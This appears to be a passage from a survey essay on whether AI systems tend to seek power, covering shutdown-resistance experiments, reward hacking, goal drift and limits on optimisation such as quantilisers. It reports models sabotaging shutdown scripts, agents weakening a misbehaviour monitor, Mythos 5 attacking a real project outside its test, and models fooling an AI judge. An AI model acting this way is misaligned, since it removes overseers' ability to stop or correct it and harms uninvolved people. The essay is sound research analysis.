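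No real system acts optimally, and few can see the whole state of the world. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Their decision-maker can use any procedure, good or bad, as long as its choices depend on some adjustable setting, such as a reward function. It is retargetable from death to survival if every setting that makes it choose death can be rearranged to make it choose survival. If each setting that leads to death has n rearrangements that lead to survival, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

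For example, a procedure might take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and choose death only if the number is 1. It optimises nothing, but five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Paul Christiano makes the reassuring point that users can change what a capable system "wants" by asking for something else, but this flexibility is also close to the condition that Turner and Tadepalli's result requires. They expect more useful training methods to be easier to retarget, and so to have stronger tendencies to pursue means that serve almost any goal. Their result concerns how many possible settings produce these tendencies, though, and people choose which settings to use.

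Neither theorem covers the step from avoiding shutdown to taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power takes power away from others.

### Whether the theorems support the fear

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also assumes that an AI's desires are random and gets a much milder result. He separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that having a thing might help an agent, and that it might be rational for the agent to pursue it. A billion pounds would help most people reach their goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to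 hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. He counts anything better than even odds as a bias, so 51% would be enough. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

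The second bias does fit the robot that blocks a change from coffee to tea. The third resembles Turner's result, and a small example shows why the two can sound so different. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown and another of which involves seizing every factory on Earth. If the rewards are random, it avoids shutdown nine times in ten but seizes the factories only one time in ten. So an agent can have a strong tendency to stay on and only a weak tendency to do anything terrible. But if seizing the factories opens up many further states, the agent has many more reasons to seize them.

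Even self-improvement, a standard item on the list, may not help an AI as much as it seems. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI that builds a more capable one faces the same problem as human developers, who can't reliably make such a system share their goals. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of reaching its goal alone. A more capable successor would have a 90% chance of reaching its own goal, but only a 50% chance of sharing the first AI's goal. Building the successor would lower the first AI's chance of success to 45%. It would make sense only if the first AI were more than two-thirds sure that the successor would share its goal. The argument doesn't apply to improvements that leave the AI's goals unchanged, such as running the same system on more computers.

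Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the case against the theorems furthest. He says the argument for catastrophe needs many agents to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Showing that many agents will seek some power is not enough. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

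He first objects that Turner and colleagues argue for the wrong claim. Their theorem suggests that an AI trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but the question was whether an AI would try to disempower humanity at all. This is a fair reading of the theorem, but resisting shutdown is dangerous even in an AI with no such plan. If the harvest program kept people from correcting it, an ordinary mistake in its objective would become permanent.

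In his second objection, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine others, the best state is in Dreamland for 90 out of 99 random goals, so by the same counting argument most agents will go there. Either this is right and the danger has an easy fix, or it is wrong because a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as more or less the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents do.

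The second answer seems better, and it weakens the theorems as predictions. The proportion of goals that favour staying on depends on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. Belrose and Pope made the same complaint about counting arguments for scheming. A defender of the theorems can answer that the real world contains far more ways for an AI to be on than off, but must then explain why the AI would care about the differences between them.

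Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He would help an old lady cross the road rather than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that three-quarters of the possible rankings put a crime first, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. His upbringing made some rankings far more likely than others, and he expects training to do the same for an AI. Turner and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that designers try to choose good reward functions, but they add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

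Russell's calculation still holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on counting goals. It requires only one goal, a chance that someone will interfere, and nothing in the system that weighs against stopping them. Thorstad's concern for other people, which keeps him from robbing a bank, is one such counterweight. It makes c much larger than p × V in the formula. Whether an AI has a similar counterweight, and whether it holds when a task becomes difficult, depends on what training produced.

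As evidence that it might, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an unacceptable means when someone describes it. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do halfway through a task, after the acceptable means had failed.

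### Models that kept themselves running

In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested something close to the coffee example in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model could read and change the shutdown program. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged it to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere, and the sabotage rate reached 97% in some versions of the test.

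Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind asked in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) whether the models were trying to survive. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini no longer resisted.

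This fits Russell's example of the coffee robot, although some take it to refute the fear of shutdown resistance. Russell supposed only that the robot had an unfinished task, not a survival instinct. It also supports LeCun, because one sentence about priorities worked as the safeguard term he had in mind. However, ambiguous instructions may not explain all of the resistance. The Palisade team found that models obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put standing instructions and where one would expect an instruction to carry more authority.

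Similar cases have occurred outside experiments. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

### An attack that nobody asked for

A model tested by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 used a more elaborate means to an assigned end when it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model turned to the real project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attack failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone. Institute staff found 19 instances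 of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two security challenges, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

The test conditions made this easier. The institute had given the models open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Record quotes the institute as admitting that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Researchers also could not tell at first whether the model knew it was dealing with real people. If it believed everyone was simulated, it would have made a dangerous mistake without being willing to harm anyone for the sake of the task.

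UK AISI tried to settle this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October with a longer technical report. The researchers recreated the situation in simulation and gave the model a summary of what it had done so far. They let it continue in some runs and asked it whether continuing would be harmful in others. According to the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the model attacked just as often.

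The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In its reasoning during the task, it often concluded without good grounds that the people were simulated. According to the Indian Express, it never made the opposite error of wrongly arguing that its targets were real, whereas honest mistakes would probably go both ways. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which is reasoning that leans toward whatever lets the model carry on with its task.

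Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis after investigating several other incidents with its models. It found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

These findings weaken two of the reassuring arguments. *Fetch The Coffee!* suggested that an AI able to understand a request would also understand which means were unacceptable, and Thorstad relied on a model's answer to a question about such means. Mythos 5 often answered such questions correctly and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may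 accept them.

The incident is weaker evidence for the full instrumental convergence thesis. The model looked for access and for influence over a maintainer, but only to finish one exercise, and these reports don't describe it trying to preserve itself or build up resources. The exercise was also about breaking into computer systems, so going from a permitted target to a forbidden one was a much smaller change than going from fetching coffee to disabling a switch.

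Anthropic's replays suggest that the incentive is only part of the explanation. Starting from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari. All four models had the same task and opportunity, so the difference must come from the models. This supports Thorstad's view that what matters is how training shapes a system, not how many goals would favour a given means. But developers can't count on each new model to be better than the last. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

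## How single-minded current models are

The arguments about instrumental goals assume a system that consistently applies its abilities to one goal. For example, a robot that disables its off switch to protect a coffee delivery has to keep pursuing the delivery long enough to do so. Language models often lack this consistency, and several groups of researchers have measured how far they fall short.

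### Effort compared with ability

A model that does a task badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its own abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than random choice. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, and towers of the two tallest average 17.5 cm. The model measures blocks imperfectly, so even at full effort its towers would average only 17 cm. If they actually average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that was worse at measuring, and could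 average only 16 cm at full effort, would score 1 for the same towers.

Nobody can observe a model's full ability directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from smaller tests. In the tower task, the model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of that size and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

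A second task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of the model's moves with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with blocks of unknown height. The team ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times in each setting, with three, four and five blocks.

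Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the conversation did not explain the drop. Averaging nine measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to about 0.27 cm. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and started building anyway.

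A model can be skilled and still score low. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given design, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design, so its score was low. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell far short of what it could have built.

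A low score doesn't show why a model put in less effort than it could have. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, and taking a ninth measurement conflicts with both. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be dividing its effort between the goal in its instructions and a goal from its training. The score could also be too high, because a model that is careless even in the small tests will seem less able than it is.

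### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how a model's mistakes vary when it attempts the same task many times. They split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. One that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. One that alternates between 100 and 120 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100. The paper calls variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", so the three models score 0%, 100% and 50% respectively.

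The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The questions came from GPQA (a test of scientific reasoning), MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and a set of questions about AI safety. The models also repaired software in the SWE-bench benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

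On every task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected. Within single questions, a model's longer attempts were also much less consistent than its shorter ones, although about as many of them were right. By contrast, allowing the models more reasoning improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

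On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at moving toward it consistently.

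Ensembling, or averaging several attempts, made o4-mini much more consistent on GPQA. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. For the model that alternates between 100 and 120, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 100 to 25 and error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. Averaging 32 attempts would cut error-incoherence to about 3%. Nearly all the remaining error would be systematic, so a developer who pools many copies of a model gets a more single-minded system, but one that also makes the copies' shared mistakes more consistently. Agents often can't average attempts this way, because they can't undo the first attempt before making the second.

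Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In an example from their blog post, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant starts reading French poetry instead, and the plant melts down. That would be reassuring about premise 2, since the AI has no secret aim, but it counts against premise 1, because the meltdown happens without anything aiming at it. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, where they expect the resulting systematic error to dominate as models become more capable.

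### What error-incoherence leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure doesn't match the ordinary meaning of incoherence. An almost perfect model can score close to 100% incoherence if its few errors are random, while a rock scores zero because it always does the same thing. Neither score measures how effectively the system pursues a goal. One commenter added that inconsistency can be the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, and so would look incoherent.

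The ratio is especially misleading about rare but serious misconduct. If a test has two outcomes, such as attacking or not attacking, the squared-error version of the ratio equals the fraction of runs in which the model behaves well. A model that attacks in 5% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 95%, however carefully it plans each attack. Mythos 5, which attacked in 83% of Anthropic's replays, scores only 17%. The replays covered a single scenario, taken from a run that had already gone wrong, but they show a newer model failing very consistently.

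The critique also disputes the paper's emphasis on larger models being less coherent. In the results for the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four out of five groups of questions. The small networks in the optimiser experiment missed their target because they lacked ability, so their failures don't show how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave. The critique is also right to reject the paper's theoretical argument that optimisers are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. Systems that write grammatical English are a vanishingly small fraction too, yet training produces them. The paper's argument makes the same mistake as counting all the ways a network could fail to learn addition.

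A co-author of the paper replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study had not measured how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The co-author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and promised revisions. The revised paper and blog post use "error-incoherence" and describe the link between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

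A commenter who defended the paper gave a better reason to care about scattered errors. A highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running right, so scattered errors are some evidence that a model is not such a system. The critic replied that a schemer could look friendly and inconsistent while anyone was measuring it. Both points are sound. Even the defender thought the results were extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

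The difficulty of the questions may explain the main trend. Models reason for longer about hard questions and also make more random mistakes on them, so the share of error due to variance would rise with reasoning length even if long reasoning did no harm. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes most of this effect, but some may remain. On a multiple-choice question, a short argument might plausibly support only one of four answers, while a long one could support any of them. Long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The trend can still help predict which tasks will produce inconsistent errors, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

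Error-incoherence also merges at least three kinds of failure. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database. It may have read a warning at the start of a long job and lost track of it. It may never have looked for the warning, although one search would have found it. Or it may have taken the warning into account and deleted the database anyway, because training left it with the wrong priorities. Researchers could tell these failures apart by repeating the warning just before the decision, and then by prompting the agent to check for warnings first. If neither step prevents the deletion, it probably reflects the agent's priorities. The other two failures reveal little about the agent's goals, and an agent prone to them might still be pursuing its task single-mindedly.

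### Distraction and drift

Arghal and colleagues separated some of these causes by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose wrong moves in a grid would often have been right if its internal map had been accurate. The model could carry out a longer task in order, fetching a key, using it to open a door on the way and reaching the goal in every run. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change its performance.

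But an object that only looked useful could distract the model from its goal. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, the model put a little of its effort into something nobody had told it to pursue.

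They also trained a second probe to predict the model's coming moves from its internal activity. Once the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. At best, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model may have done little long-range planning, or it may have stored a long plan in a form that the probe couldn't read.

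Longer jobs give an agent more chances to exchange its goal for another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a stock-trading simulation that Arike and others had developed in 2025. The instructions tell the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. No investment serves both goals. The researchers calculate drift as

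drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

If the agent has invested everything, drift is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. With $70 of every $100 in profitable stocks and $30 in green ones, drift is 0.3. This makes drift an unusually direct measure of how the agent divides its effort between goals.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, drifted from its goal under this pressure. The newer models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only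 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably corrected the portfolio.

In another test, the agent had to cut emissions first and switch to profit once it passed a threshold. Most newer models noticed when to switch. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after a long first phase, many put new money into profitable stocks and failed to sell the green ones they already held. Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once it was told that the budget included existing holdings. Clearer instructions had a similar effect in the shutdown tests.

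Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal after 15 rounds by rewriting the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. A model's general tendency to obey its developer's instructions over a user's did not reliably predict whether it would drift. A second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, showed that how much drift a model inherited also depended heavily on the setting.

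Inherited drift is some evidence against premise 2. The people running the simulation had told the new agent to seek profit, but the record of another agent's choices led it to put some of its money toward something else. This could matter wherever agents hand work to one another. However, Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift by holding firmly to its goal may also be harder to correct and better able to keep up a deception.

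### Longer tasks

Despite these lapses, models finish much longer tasks than they used to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the second figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

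This growth could occur even if agents' errors are random. Suppose an agent has a 5.6% chance of ruining its work in each hour's worth of a task. It will finish a 12-hour task about half the time. If training halves that chance, the horizon doubles to 24 hours, even though the remaining errors are still random. So Soares may be right that long tasks require persistence, but a longer horizon could also come from fewer random errors.

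Real failures are less evenly spread than in this example. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never completed. Those failures were consistent across runs, but the most likely cause is a missing ability rather than a different goal.

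METR's original tasks have become too short for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

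METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities involved in AI research as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

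Results from ordinary work are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Even in October, they failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tidier tasks.

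Most direct measurements of single-mindedness are of models that are now old. Everitt and colleagues tested theirs in spring 2025, and Hägele and colleagues did their research that summer. The newest models in the drift study are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025. METR has measured newer models, but a time horizon measures the length of task a model can finish, not how much of its ability it uses or which goal it serves. The improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 suggests the older results understate how firmly newer models hold to a task.

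## What happens when the pressure is limited on purpose

Carelessness and distraction accidentally limit how hard current models pursue a goal. Developers can also limit the pressure deliberately, without changing its target. In the earlier illustration of over-optimisation, picking the best of 147 answers gave better results than picking the best of 60,000, although both searches used the same faulty reward model. Such a limit could help even where the direction claim fails, because it would also weaken the pursuit of goals that nobody chose.

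### Stopping at "good enough"

A person looking for a flat usually stops at the first one that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses this example to explain satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for aiming at an acceptable level instead of the best one. AI agents could do the same, since several plans will usually be good enough, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

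Suppose the program that divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river has to produce a harvest of at least 7, which takes 49 units. If it tries small amounts first, it stops at 49 and leaves 51 units for the river. If it tries 100 first, it stops there, because that also meets the threshold, and the river runs dry. The rule "at least 7" does not favour either plan. An agent could also meet its threshold by building a second AI that maximises, since a maximiser would almost always clear it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats this as an obvious objection to satisficing.

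An upper limit helps a little. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies agents that aim for an expected result within a target range and use performance and safety criteria to choose how to reach it. A harvest between 7 and 7.2 needs between 49 and about 52 units of water. But the program could still take all 100 units and pour away the excess, unless its designers had included the river in the safety criteria.

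Picking at random from the acceptable plans is safer than taking whichever comes first. If the program considers only whole units, 52 splits give a harvest of at least 7, and only one of them takes all the water, so the chance of a dry river is about 2%.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into a general method in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser chooses an action in four steps:

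1. Start with a trusted base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the objective.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1, the system imitates the base. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximiser. Developers can change the objective, which sets the target, separately from q, which sets how strongly the system optimises for it.

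Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do, and the proof is short. Let b(a) be the base probability of action a. Step 3 discards most actions, and step 4 scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add to 1, which means dividing them by q. No action can therefore have a probability above b(a)/q. If H(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ sum of b(a) × H(a)/q = (expected harm of the base)/q

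Suppose a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and anything else as 0, and one base action in 1,000 is catastrophic. The expected harm of a base action is then 0.001, so with q = 0.01 the bound is 0.1. The worst case occurs when all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%, where they make up a tenth of the probability. A maximiser would take the top-ranked action, and if that action were catastrophic, the expected harm would be 1.

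The proof doesn't depend on the objective, so the bound holds even for a terrible one. If a programming error flipped the objective's sign, the quantiliser's expected harm would still be at most 100 times that of the base. No one needs to know which actions are harmful either, as long as those actions are rare in the base.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as a single draw would. Picking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. But the quantiliser's choice ranks higher on average, 99.5% of the way up the list compared with 99.0% for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no method with the same guarantee does better on the objective than the quantiliser.

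### What breaks the bound

The bound is useful only if actions drawn from the base distribution cause little harm on average. If the base harm is 0.02 instead of 0.001, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing when harm can't exceed 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. Testing helps, but ruling out rarer catastrophes takes far more of it. About 3,000 harmless actions in a row would give 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophe is below one in 1,000, while the same confidence that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion.

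A base that treats all options equally may be a particularly bad choice. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilisers with such a base among the decision rules they analyse for a tendency to seek power. A base drawn from human behaviour would probably be safer, because people rarely try to seize control of everything. A language model that imitates people could supply this base, but if training has already taught the model to cheat, cheating may not be rare in it.

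Ordinary actions with very large effects also weaken the guarantee. Suppose that half of all product launches do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm. Launches are neutral on average, but their expected harm is 50 units if the good is not subtracted. With q = 0.01, the bound on expected harm is 5,000 units, far more than the worst launch could do. If the harmful products sell best and the objective is sales, the quantiliser will choose only harmful ones.

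Repeated choices are a problem too. Suppose a system makes 1,000 choices, each scoring between 0 and 1, and the base's scores are spread evenly over that range. Quantilising each choice separately with q = 0.01 gives an average score of 0.995. If harm adds up across choices, the total is still at most 100 times that of the base. But some harm comes from combinations, as when individually harmless trades together crash a market, and a given combination can be up to 100¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base. The system could instead rank whole sequences of choices and sample from the top 1% of those. This restores the original bound, but the average score per choice falls to about 0.52, barely above the base's 0.5.

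The method is weakest on tasks that the base almost never solves. If people find a cure for some disease in one attempt in a billion, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million. To succeed almost every time, it needs a q no larger than the base's success rate, so the bound on harm becomes

(base harm)/(base success rate)

With a base harm of 0.001, the bound on harm is 0.01 for a task that people manage one time in ten. For a task they manage one time in 10,000, the bound is 10, which gives no protection. A quantiliser is therefore useful mainly where success is already much more common than disaster.

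*When to use quantilization* points out that Taylor's result assumes actions may be much worse than the objective indicates but not much better. If hidden losses are limited and hidden gains are not, maximising can be better. If both are unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. According to the post, this last case best fits fully general, autonomous tasks, because their effects could spread very far.

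### Penalties for straying

A quantiliser limits the pressure that a system applies when it chooses an action. Developers more often limit training pressure, by penalising a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the model's divergence from the reference. Here β = 1/λ, where λ is the dial described earlier. In the ideal solution, when one answer scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other is e^(1/β) times what it was in the reference model. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the reference toward high-reward answers.

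The penalty applies to average divergence, so it doesn't cap each action as a quantiliser does. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a model gave a one-in-a-trillion answer once in 10,000 tries and hardly diverged on average. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could give that answer at most once in ten billion tries. The penalty also does little to prevent shortcuts that the reference already takes occasionally. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that a model is penalised for giving answers that were unlikely under the reference, but not for abandoning good answers the reference would have given. A very strong penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones.

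In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without the penalty. They also tested gradient regularisation, which steers training away from places where a tiny change in the model would change its reward sharply. They reasoned that such sharp peaks often come from quirks in the reward. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, with rewards from either a fixed rule or another small language model acting as judge. The table gives the models' true accuracy.

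| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | Divergence penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

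When an AI judge graded the answers, training without a penalty nearly destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems, and adding the penalty prevented this. Models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge had the correct answers. When a fixed rule did the grading, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases without holding the model near its starting point, though Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a broad region where the reward is wrong.

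*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy. That seems right, but the penalty raises accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%, so it is worth using when nobody can fix the proxy.

### Stopping early

Developers can also let training run freely and stop it when the results get worse. They don't have to choose a penalty in advance, but they need a warning signal that the model hasn't learned to fool.

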